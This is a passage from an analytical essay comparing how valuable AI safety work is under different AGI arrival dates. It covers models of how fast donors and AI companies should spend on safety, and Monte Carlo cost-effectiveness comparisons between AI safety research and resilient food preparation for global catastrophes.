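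The answer reverses because, in the second model, the extra unit of work grows as fast as the total, so a long wait does not shrink its share. In the first model, it stays one unit while everyone else's work accumulates, so it is a small part of a very large total if AI arrives late. In the second model, a factor of 3 for past work replaces the factor of 15 that came from relevance and total work.

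Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the two models err in opposite directions, and he expects the truth to contain some of each. The second model favours late arrival too much, because real fields don't grow exponentially for decades without levelling off, and some of their growth comes from outside events. It also assumes that work on one problem never helps the other to grow, though he couldn't tell which way that assumption changes the result. Giving the two results equal weight on a logarithmic scale produces a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of early arrival. The ratio favours early arrival until the second model has about three quarters of the weight.

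The true ratio could also lie outside the range between the models. In an essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt notes that extra work can attract other funders, but can also push them away because they see fewer good opportunities left. He guesses that extra money has little effect on others in the very short term, may attract more in the medium term, and may displace some in the long term. Displacement over several decades would mainly reduce the value of work aimed at late arrival, which could raise the ratio above 3.3.

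Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion in the 2015 paper is that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concludes that people who work on late arrival should choose projects mostly for their ability to attract attention and further work. He sees only weak support for shifting effort towards early arrival. Another of his reasons for that shift is that people hate looking silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the work will probably look like a waste, even if it was a sensible bet.

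### The same formula for any two risks

The appendix to the paper replaces *S* and *L* with any two existential risks, *A* and *B*, and adds a term for difficulty:

*v*(*A*)/*v*(*B*) = [*p*(*A*)/*p*(*B*)] × [*c*(*A*)/*c*(*B*)] × [*n*(*A*)/*n*(*B*)] × [*r*(*B*)/*r*(*A*)]

The *c* term comes from an essay in which Cotton-Barratt models problems of unknown difficulty. He supposes that a problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve and that doing less achieves nothing. Nobody knows the amount, but it lies somewhere between *D*₁ and *D*₂, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. The chance that *z* units of work are enough is then ln(*z*/*D*₁)/ln(*D*₂/*D*₁). The slope of this curve is

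1 / [*z* × ln(*D*₂/*D*₁)]

so *c* is 1/ln(*D*₂/*D*₁). If the plausible difficulties of one problem span three orders of magnitude, its *c* is 1/6.9. If those of another span six, its *c* is 1/13.8. Being unsure over twice as many orders of magnitude therefore only halves the value of the next unit, which is why the simple version leaves *c* out. The term can matter much more if one of the problems may be impossible to solve, because *c* then has to be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists.

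Now let *A* be AI and *B* a sun-blocking catastrophe. If AGI comes earlier, several terms change:

- *p*(*B*) falls, because food preparation has fewer useful years. The paper defines *p* as the absolute probability of facing a problem, so it should leave out catastrophes that AGI would prevent or make irrelevant.
- *p*(*A*) rises slightly, since there is less time for something else to destroy civilisation before AGI arrives.
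- *r*(*A*) falls, unless funders respond by spending faster.
- *n*(*A*) probably rises for work on current AI systems, but it drops to zero for any project that can't finish in time.
- *r*(*B*) also falls, because food preparation has fewer years in which to attract money. This makes up for some of the drop in *p*(*B*).

The date has no obvious effect on *n*(*B*), or on either *c*.

The formula needs two adjustments before it can compare these causes. It treats failure on either problem as an existential catastrophe, so *p*(*B*) has to count only the sun-blocking catastrophes that also ruin humanity's long-term future. Its model of difficulty also fits one-off research questions better than familiar engineering. Cotton-Barratt separates problems of unknown difficulty from tasks that people can repeat at a predictable cost. Finding out whether a paper mill can switch to making sugar within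 months may be a problem of unknown difficulty, but converting the hundredth mill is a repeatable task. Logarithmic returns are therefore more plausible for planning and pilot studies than for large-scale construction.

### If early arrival is no longer unlikely

The median of 0.22 is from 2015, and expectations have changed a lot since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives, the experts give a 25% chance that it does so in 2039 or earlier and a 50% chance that it does so in 2050 or earlier. Interpolating between those dates, and starting the 20 years in 2026, gives a *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) of about 0.7. Forecasters on the website Metaculus give at least a 75% chance that the first general AI system will arrive by October 2036, which implies a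 ratio of 3 or more.

The ratio also depends on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which puts the ratio slightly above 1. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which would probably put the ratio well below 1.

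The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It increases *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) first to 1 and then to 2, varies *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) across the range that the Oxford researchers gave, and keeps their medians for the other terms.

| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | First model, *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) = 1.4 | First model, 10 | First model, 30 | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (2015 median) | 0.46 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 0.66 |
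| 1 | 2.1 | 15 | 45 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 30 | 90 | 6 |

With either of the higher probabilities, every result favours early arrival. The two models stop disagreeing about direction once *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) passes one third.

A ratio of 10 for total work still seems reasonable. If a field grows at a steady rate, its total work eventually grows at the same rate. Forethought reports growth of 10% to 25% a year for the effective altruism community. At those rates, a field would have done 6.7 to 87 times as much work if AI arrives in 30 years as it would if AI arrives in 10. Growth of 25% a year is unlikely to last that long, and some of the work may prove irrelevant if the field has to start again on a new kind of AI.

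Changing only the probability is less safe, because people shift their work towards the date they expect. If the share of work aimed at early arrival rises in proportion to its probability, *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) falls as fast as *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) rises, and the first model's answer stays at 3.3. The second model has a similar weakness, since researchers may well have done more work on early arrival than on late arrival since 2015. If *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) is now one third instead of 3, the second model gives 0.33 and 0.67 in the bottom two rows, which again favours work aimed at late arrival. Ord's worry that the field now focuses too much on early arrival would suggest a lower ratio, but nobody seems to have measured it.

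The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as early. If the boundary is five years instead of twenty, Ord's one in five chance gives a ratio of about 0.25, which is almost the 2015 figure. Someone who accepts his estimate could therefore find that the two models still give different results.

For a comparison with another cause, *v*(*S*) matters more than the ratio of *v*(*S*) to *v*(*L*). If *S* and *L* are the only possibilities, raising *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) from 0.22 to 1 raises *p*(*S*) from 18% to 50%. With everything else fixed, work aimed at early arrival becomes 2.8 times as valuable, and work aimed at late arrival loses about 40% of its value. The ratio of their values rises 4.5-fold, but no safety project becomes 4.5 times as valuable. A donor already funding work on early arrival should expect that work to become at most 2.8 times as valuable from this change in probability, and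 less if other donors respond to it too.

### How much depends on logarithmic returns

The last lines of the 2015 paper say that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". To test this assumption, suppose the value of the next unit is proportional to *r* to the power −*η*. Returns are logarithmic when *η* = 1 and diminish more slowly when *η* is lower. In the first model, the total-work term becomes [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)] to the power *η*. Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell has an *η* of 0.375, which reduces the factor of 10 to 2.4. The 2015 medians then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 2.4, or about 0.8, so work aimed at late arrival comes out ahead in the first model as well. The break-even value of *η* is about 0.48.

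GiveWell's curve describes a different kind of giving, so it may be a poor guide to AI safety. But Cotton-Barratt himself found a case close to the break-even point. His spreadsheet models a field with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, where people work on all the unsolved problems at once. As total work grows from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 1.4 (an *η* of about 0.49), compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, which is nearly logarithmic. He doubts that the 100-problem case is realistic, because real fields usually open up new questions as they grow, and in his model the problems run out.

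Slower diminishing returns affect the second model too. They make a 1% increase in a large total worth more than a 1% increase in a small one, which favours late arrival. With *η* at 0.375, *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) at 10 and *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) increased to 1, the first model gives 3.6 and the second gives 0.7, so the two models again give opposite answers. With *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) at 2, both favour early arrival.

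The formula can also fail when AGI is very close. Logarithmic returns apply only if the total work is in the range where success is possible. If the easiest solution would take ten years and AGI arrives in two, *r*(*S*) is very small and the formula makes the next unit of work look extremely valuable, but that unit would achieve nothing.

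## Models of how fast to spend money on AI safety

Cotton-Barratt's formula compares work done today, but a donor can also invest money and spend it later. Money spent on safety now may produce research before AGI arrives, while invested money grows and can buy more research later, provided AGI hasn't arrived first.

In the simplest case, whether to spend now or save depends on the yearly return on investments, *r*, and the yearly chance that AGI arrives, *h*, both assumed constant. If a dollar always buys the same amount of useful research, and leftover money is worthless once AGI arrives, a dollar saved for *t* years is worth about e^((*r* − *h*)*t*) times as much as one spent today. Saving is better when *r* is larger than *h*. An even chance of AGI within 8 years makes *h* nearly 9%, which is more than most investors can expect to earn. An even chance within 28 years makes it about 2.5%.

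This leaves out a lot, including that a large sum spent all at once buys less research per dollar. The models below add some of what is missing. They address how fast to spend an AI safety budget, not whether AI safety should get that budget. Even if a donor is right to spend safety money quickly, the next dollar could do more good if spent on resilient foods.

### Dickens's model

In 2021 Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive sooner. In the model, a single funder represents all AI safety donors and starts with a fixed amount of capital. The funder chooses once a decade, for two centuries, how much to spend on research and invests the rest.

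In this model, making AGI safe takes a fixed but unknown amount of research. If the funder has bought enough by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money left over. If not, everyone dies and the outcome is worth nothing. The time until AGI arrives and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, so a median of 30 years until AGI still leaves a real chance that it takes 300.

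In the model, a funder should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Within a few decades of the median date for AGI, the funder should start spending about 30% of the capital per decade, or 3% a year, then slow down if that date passes without AGI. With a median of 2050, the peak rate is 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even with a median only ten years away, the rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% a year afterwards.

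The low rates depend heavily on the value the model gives to leftover money. An earlier draft gave it no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version, spending was also faster when AGI was closer, but it used a much larger share of the fund each decade and sometimes all of it at once. Dickens changed this because a funder who can't use money for anything else will obviously spend a lot on safety.

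He also applied the model to labour, with growth of the field taking the place of investment. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs and can grow by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan in the model is for everyone to work on growth until 2050 and for about 30% of labour to go to direct research after that. This resembles Ord's 2014 advice but is much more extreme. Under this plan, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the field has done any direct research. The plan is still best in the model because a field so small would probably have failed anyway.

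### Cook and Corlouer's model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) also imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. The funder chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. *Research* covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models, or roughly the ability to make AGI go well if the funder had full control of it. *Influence* is how much control the funder has over AGI's development, through personal connections or policy, for example.

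Let *M* be the fund, *a* yearly spending on research and *b* yearly spending on influence, all in millions of dollars. The fund changes at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *a* − *b*

The return *r* starts at 20% a year, which is roughly how fast they thought the effective altruism community's money had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%. With their standard inputs, the stock of research *R* changes at the rate

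d*R*/d*t* = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

The exponent of 0.3 produces diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending yields only 2^0.3, or 1.23 times, as much new research. The last term means that research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. For influence, *I*, the equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) × *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The term *I*^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some. The factor *c*(*t*) is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. They guess it had fallen to 0.6 by 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02 as more people compete to influence AI companies.

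Together, the two stocks determine how well prepared the world is:

*z* = [*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *γ* is the weight on research, and *ρ* sets how easily research can replace influence. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When *ρ* is very low, the scarcer one limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer set *ρ* to 0.3 because they see the problem as mainly technical but don't think anyone can solve it in practice without influencing the developers.

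The probability of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, *Q*(*t*), is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*z* − *z*₀)))

This is the logistic curve from the discussion of leverage, with *l* setting how steep it is and *z*₀ the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance. Nobody knows the arrival date, so the funder averages success over all possible dates. The best schedule is the one that maximises

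*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

with the integral running from today onwards. The function *p*(*t*) is the AI timeline. The last factor discounts success by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might make the safety work irrelevant first. (A nuclear winter is one such catastrophe, so food preparation could slightly reduce this discount.)

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050. Fast spending gives a 30% chance of success if it arrives in 2030 and 40% if it arrives in 2050, while slow spending gives 15% and 60%. Without discounting, slow spending has a higher average chance of success (37.5%) than fast spending (35%). With discounting from 2022, the averages are 0.242 for fast spending and 0.235 for slow spending, so the funder should spend fast.

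### What the schedules look like

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The curve was less steep in the harder cases, so preparation helped more slowly. The table gives average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the fund. The figure in brackets is the gain in *U* compared with spending a constant 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence.

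| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5% (+2%) |

These figures are approximate, and the study is inconsistent about the hard case. Elsewhere it gives 6% for 2040 and either 6.5% or 9% for 2050. The results clearly support much faster spending if the median is 2030, but they don't establish how the hard case differs between 2040 and 2050.

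A harder problem means spending faster if AGI is probably close, but more slowly if it is further away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder on its flat lower part who has several decades can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but one who expects AGI in eight years doesn't have time to do that.

The gains are relative, so a 12% improvement on a small chance of success adds little in absolute terms. They are also measured against a particular benchmark. The best schedule is usually only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment gains and keeping the fund constant. Much of the benefit therefore comes from spending well above 4%, and following the exact schedule matters less.

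A funder can spend at a high rate without shrinking its fund. If its money grows by 20% a year and it spends 15%, the fund still grows. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its money a year, which left that money growing almost as fast as if it had spent nothing.

When AGI is probably near, saving money in case it arrives late was only occasionally the best plan. In one example where it was, the median arrival date is 2030, the chance of success if AGI came immediately is 0.1%, the discount rate is only 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. Success is then very unlikely if AGI arrives early, so the funder loses little by waiting. Conversely, even with a median of 2050, the funder should spend fast now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

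Cook later ran a version that used a range of values for most inputs instead of single guesses. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. He had few samples and called the results preliminary. They still seem more useful than the 35%, since no funder knows which cell of the table is right. They are also much closer to Dickens's figures, and the 4% benchmark falls within the best range for a constant rate.

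### A warning before AGI

The main results assume that the funder gets no warning of AGI. In a separate test, the funder learns that AGI is a fixed time away and can spend some of the remaining money before it arrives. Spending 10% of the fund over six months raised *U* by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Unexpectedly, the chance of a warning also made it better to spend faster before any warning came. Cook and Corlouer suggest that this chance works like having more money to start with, which also raised the best spending rate in their model.

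These two results are the least reliable in the study. The model lowers the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05 to make rushed research less productive. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $800 million a year produces 800^0.3 = 7.4 units of research a year normally and 800^0.05 = 1.4 in a rush. Measured in billions, the same spending is 0.8, which produces 0.94 units normally and 0.99 in a rush, so rushing makes research slightly more productive. The choice of units shouldn't affect a model's recommendations. One reviewer who found this problem thought the model was broadly on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

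The model's inputs are also rough. They are about 40 estimates by Cook, who says he spent at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more. The method for finding the best spending schedule can fail to find it. The model also crudely simplifies research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far away.

### Why the models disagree

If AGI is eight to ten years away, Dickens recommends spending 5% of funds a year, while Cook and Corlouer recommend 25% to 35%. Part of the difference arises because money left over after AGI has value in Dickens's model but not in Cook and Corlouer's.

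Dickens also assumes that money can turn into research instantly and at any scale, so his funder can wait and then buy a lot at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this produces much less research than spreading out the spending. Spending $1 billion in a single year gives 1,000^0.3, or about 8 units of research, while spending $100 million a year for ten years gives about 40. Their funder has to start early to avoid this loss, and also because the price of influence rises over time, which Dickens's model doesn't include.

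Cook and Corlouer also found that slower growth of the fund called for a lower spending rate, probably because the money had to last. Their assumption of 20% annual growth was already doubtful. Of the $32.3 billion they counted as effective altruist wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. Without his fortune, the growth since 2015 comes to about 6% a year. The collapse also showed that saved money can disappear before anyone spends it, which neither of the main models allowed for.

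Nobody seems to have run both models on the same inputs, so the size of each effect is unknown. Both models still imply that money should be spent faster if AI arrives earlier, even though they were built quite differently.

### What the model implies about the next dollar

Cook and Corlouer came closest to addressing whether AI safety deserves the money when they tested how *U* changes with the size of the fund. On their standard inputs, a fund of $4 billion gives a *U* of 0.317, and 10% more money raises it to 0.332. That is 1.5 percentage points for $400 million, or about $27,000 per one-in-a-million increase. Rethink Priorities' rough estimate for food pilots was $2.6 million, almost 100 times as much.

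Between $2 billion and $40 billion, each doubling of the fund adds about 10 to 12 percentage points to *U*, so returns are close to logarithmic. Cook and Corlouer assume a far larger effect than Denkenberger and colleagues, who expect a doubling of safety work to avert only 3% of the bad scenarios. The $27,000 mostly reflects a guess about how steep the success curve is, so it would be a mistake to rank the causes by it. If the curve is flatter, or companies would do much of the research anyway, the next dollar is worth much less.

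### Changes in expected arrival

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) extended the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken AI timeline. It compared a median of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the later timeline and switched to the earlier one gained about 40% in *U*, and one who switched the other way gained about 20%. When the problem was hard, funders who had been wrongly confident that AGI was near gained the most, because they would otherwise have spent money they needed later.

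Smaller corrections, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the two timelines, made very little difference to the result. A funder should therefore probably respond to large changes in forecasts and ignore most small ones.

The model depends on the number of years until AGI, not the calendar year. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, which is equivalent to a 2034 median today. On the forecasts quoted earlier, Metaculus forecasters are therefore near the top row of the table, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are between the other two rows. The percentages probably no longer apply, because the fund, the price of influence and the state of the research have all changed since 2022.

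### More money is coming

Recent writing for individual donors mostly argues for giving sooner, but for another reason. Jeff Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to give away billions of dollars after it went public. The organisations he most wanted to support might then have more money than they could use, because programmes take time to expand. He usually gives half his income and was considering using savings to give more first. Similarly, *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* (2026) withdraws earlier advice to save and give later, arguing that donors will soon have funded many of the best opportunities.

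Cook and Corlouer briefly tested adding a steady flow of new funders and doubted that it would change their recommendations much. Their funder controls all the money, whereas Kaufman controls only his own, so their view doesn't contradict his. If other donors triple total yearly spending on safety over three years, then with Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, the next dollar will buy 3^(−0.7), or 46%, as much research as it does now. To break even, a donor who waits needs investments that more than double in those three years, which takes a return of about 29% a year.

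Another argument is that some opportunities will disappear. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) points to the US midterm elections and an administration still forming its AI policy, and claims that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that one in 2028 can't. This is plausible for political work but gives little reason to think the same holds for technical research. Neither argument shows that safety is the best use of the money. If new donors are about to meet the field's funding needs, a small donor might reasonably conclude that it is better to give to another cause.

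### When an AI company should do its safety research

Newer models study how AI companies use *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) rather than how donors spend money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safe. The modelled period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed.

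Gan finds that if the company takes the extra compute for safety from customers, it should do more of the safety work early. Danger builds throughout the period, so safety knowledge gained early protects against more of it. In his main scenario, giving up 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during those 18 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data.

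In some economic growth models, society should instead spend a larger share on safety as it gets richer. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), learning depends on the share of a company's compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A given share therefore doesn't become more productive if the company waits until it has more compute, whereas a donor who waits can buy more research with the investment returns. Gan also considers cases where stronger AI makes later research more productive, or where early knowledge loses value as AI changes. Either can make it worth waiting if the gain is larger than the danger from leaving earlier systems less protected. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces that danger.

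### Spending early on food preparation

Denkenberger and colleagues argue that donors should spend most of the roughly $100 million for resilient foods within a few years, and a smaller amount afterwards to keep the preparations up to date. Their argument doesn't depend on forecasting when a catastrophe will happen, because a nuclear war or a large eruption could happen at any time, and unfinished preparations wouldn't help. They also expect the money to be easy to spend quickly, because experts already exist. For instance, biofuel engineers know how to turn plant fibre into sugar, and a funder could ask them for proposals.

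They estimate that each year of faster preparation would increase the long-term value of humanity's future by a mean of 0.2% in the S model, which uses a survey of risk researchers, and 0.008% in the E model, which uses Sandberg's own inputs. The ranges are 0.001% to 0.6% and about 0.004% to 0.02%. To see where the means come from, multiply the yearly chance of a catastrophe by the share of the future it would destroy and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. For nuclear war in the S model, this is

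0.6% × 42% × 30% ≈ 0.08%

Disasters that cut world harvests by around 10%, such as extreme weather on several continents, add about 0.12%. So more than half of the 0.2% comes from disasters smaller than a full-scale sun-blocking catastrophe. In the E model, nearly all of the value comes from nuclear war, because Sandberg thinks the smaller disasters would hardly affect the long-term future.

If investments return 5%, delaying a $100 million programme by a year saves $5 million. In the S model, the delay gives up 0.2% of the future, equivalent to 2,000 one-in-a-million reductions in risk, so it saves $2,500 for each reduction lost. In the E model, where the mean cost is $40 million, the saving per reduction lost is $25,000. Even at the bottom of the S model's range, it is $500,000, less than the $1 million that Zhang was comfortable paying. A donor who accepts these inputs and has already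 decided to fund food preparation should therefore not wait.

The case for spending quickly is weaker if rushing makes research less productive. With the exponent of 0.3 that Cook and Corlouer use for safety research, spending $100 million over three years would produce less than half as much research as spending it over ten. Denkenberger and colleagues would presumably reply that food research can draw on established industries. This seems reasonable for engineering, but some pilot plants may take years to build regardless of funding.

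They also conclude that resilient foods should receive more money than AI safety in the near term, because they compare the $100 million for food with safety funding of about $10 million a year. The safety figure was out of date by 2022. Cook and Corlouer report that Open Philanthropy alone spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, whereas the food money spread over four years is $25 million a year. These numbers don't support the conclusion, but they don't affect the argument for spending the food money quickly.

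The loss from delaying preparations also depends on why they eventually stop being useful. If plans go out of date 20 years after they are made, starting a year earlier mostly moves the protected period forward by a year, but if AGI ends the need for them on a fixed date, starting a year earlier adds a full year of protection. In that second case, a one-year delay loses a twentieth of the total benefit if AGI is 20 years away and a fifth if it is five years away. Earlier AGI would make food preparation less valuable overall but give anyone who still wanted to fund it a stronger reason to start at once.

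## The simulation that compared AI safety with resilient foods

A schedule for spending on AI safety is only useful to a donor who has already chosen that cause. Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety research with resilient foods, using a single simulation to estimate how much of humanity's long-run potential a dollar spent on each would protect. In the simulation, resilient foods protected more per dollar at every level of spending they considered. However, some of their published figures are inconsistent with each other, and the ranking is much more reliable for the first few million dollars than for a whole $100 million programme.

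### Forerunners and a sister study

Denkenberger posted an early version, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, on a forum in 2018. He estimated that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would be 300 times as cost-effective as AI safety, the average dollar of a $100 million programme 15 times, and the last dollar 3 times. These ratios were about ten times those in his 2017 analysis, which counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover. The 2018 version added other ways a famine could damage the long-term future, such as making totalitarianism more likely. One commenter objected that his range for the risk of nuclear war went up to 7% a year, which would mean a war about every 14 years, although the world had gone 75 years without one.

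In the sister study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), the same four researchers used nearly the same model of AI safety to compare it with preparations for solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyber attacks that cut off electricity over large areas. The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million and include backup radios and instructions for farming with hand tools and animals. With inputs partly from a conference poll, the average dollar spent on these preparations did 100 times as much good as the next dollar spent on AI safety. With Sandberg's inputs, it did only a fifth as much. In a forum draft of the study, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues wrote that AI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total. This is consistent with their results because preparing for a loss of electricity is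 so neglected.

### How a Monte Carlo model works

A Monte Carlo model calculates with inputs whose exact values are unknown. The modeller gives each input a range of possible values and says how likely each value is. A computer then draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In one run the food programme might cost $30 million and stay useful for 40 years, and in the next it might cost $150 million and stay useful for six. Together, the results show how uncertain the answer is, given the ranges the modeller chose.

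Denkenberger and colleagues ran the simulation up to 32,000 times, using a method that spreads the draws evenly across each input's range. Most of the inputs follow log-normal distributions, in which a few very high values pull the mean above the median. The gap between the two makes a large difference to the results.

Each run estimates the share of humanity's long-run potential that a dollar protects when spent on food preparation, and the share it protects when spent on AI safety. The S and E models differ only in their inputs for food. The S model takes its most speculative inputs from a survey that eight risk researchers answered, and the rest mainly from Denkenberger. The E model uses Sandberg's figures.

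### The food side

For any one kind of catastrophe, the calculation is roughly

benefit per dollar = (*p* × *T* × *L* × *m*) / *C*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe and *T* is the useful period in years. *L* is the share of humanity's long-run potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and *m* is the share of that loss that the food programme would avert. *C* is the cost of the programme. The models make this calculation for two kinds of catastrophe and add the results. One is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which represents all the sun-blocking catastrophes. The other is a sudden loss of about 10% of world harvests.

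The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of each input, with the mean in brackets.

| Input | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million ($80 million) | $10–100 million ($40 million) |
| Useful period | 5–50 years (20) | 30–150 years (75) |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006–2% (0.6%) | 0.02–1.5% (0.5%) |
| Yearly chance of a 10% harvest loss | 1–8% (3%) | 0.5–1.5% (0.9%) |
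| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 1–90% (42%) | 5–10% (7%) |
| Potential lost in a 10% harvest loss | 0.03–40% (13%) | 0.001–0.1% (0.03%) |
| Share of the nuclear-war loss averted | 3–90% (30%) | 10–50% (20%) |
| Share of the harvest-loss damage averted | 2–70% (30%) | 10–70% (30%) |

*Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) had already estimated the S model's cost and useful period, but only for 10% harvest losses. The 2022 paper assumes that the same money would prepare for both kinds of catastrophe. To show that $80 million is plausible, it notes that a pilot plant for a new chemical process usually costs $1 million to $20 million. Sandberg's much longer useful period is roughly the time industry takes to replace its infrastructure.

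The S model uses a 0.6% annual probability of nuclear war, a figure based on a 2013 analysis of how false alarms could lead to one. Denkenberger and colleagues fitted the 2013 estimates with a beta distribution, a common way to describe an uncertain probability. Its mean is α/(α + β), and their values of α = 0.61 and β = 30.19 give about 2% a year. Each year without such a war adds 1 to β, so the 47 years since 1975, when the current US warning systems came into use, raise β to 77.19 and lower the mean to just under 0.8%. They then kept adding war-free years for the next half century and took the average, which is 0.6%. This largely answers the commenter's objection from 2018. The figure leaves out deliberate attacks and any war with China, so it could easily be too low.

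They also allowed for *moral hazard*, the chance that leaders who know about a backup food supply will take less care to avoid a nuclear war or will build more weapons. During the Cold War, the discovery of nuclear winter raised the expected number of deaths about tenfold, and arsenals then shrank by about 20%, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10%. From this they calculated that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of preparing. They used 4% in the S model to be cautious, and Sandberg used 0.4%. Neither is large enough to affect the ranking.

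The main result can be reproduced by hand. In the S model, preparation protects about 0.19% of humanity's potential a year (rounded to 0.2% earlier), or 3.9% over 20 years. Dividing the $80 million cost by 3.9% gives about $2,100 per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, if a partial loss of the future counts in proportion to its size. In the E model, preparation protects only 0.007% a year, but for 75 years and at half the cost, which gives about $7,500. Both figures are averages over the whole programme.

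### The AI side

The AI side comes from a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which drew on work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. Denkenberger and colleagues say this was the only credible public model of its kind, and they changed several of its inputs.

| Input | 5th–95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over the next 100 years | 2.3–38% | 16% |
| Share of that risk from AGI | 6.4–58% | 26% |
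| Existential risk from AGI, estimated directly | 0.8–20% | 8% |
| Safety researchers by the time risky AGI exists | 90–1,000 | about 500 |
| Eventual researchers for each one added now | 0.75–5 | 2.3 |
| Further bad scenarios averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1–10% | 3% |
| Cost of one research career | $3–10 million | $6 million |

The first three rows give two estimates of the risk from AGI that remains after all the safety work people are already expected to do. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 4%, and the third row is a direct estimate of 8%. Denkenberger and colleagues give the first method two thirds of the weight, because splitting the question into two steps requires more thought. The combined estimate is about 5.5%.

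The first extra researcher averts about 1.4 times 3%/500 of the bad scenarios, as calculated earlier. Adding one researcher now also leads others to join, for a total of 2.3. The benefit per dollar is therefore

3%/500 × 1.4 × 2.3 × 5.5% / $6 million ≈ 1.8 × 10^(−12)

This is roughly two in a trillion. One career lowers existential risk by about 11 in a million, at a cost of about $570,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction. The simple model in the microdoom post gave 49 in a million per career, so the 2022 paper's estimate for safety research is lower, but not drastically lower.

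One of these inputs favors AI safety. The model omits the salaries of the 1.3 extra researchers who join later. If donors had to pay for all 2.3 careers, AI safety would be less than half as cost-effective. On the other hand, this calculation is for a dollar added after $3 billion of other spending, and the average dollar for safety could do much more good.

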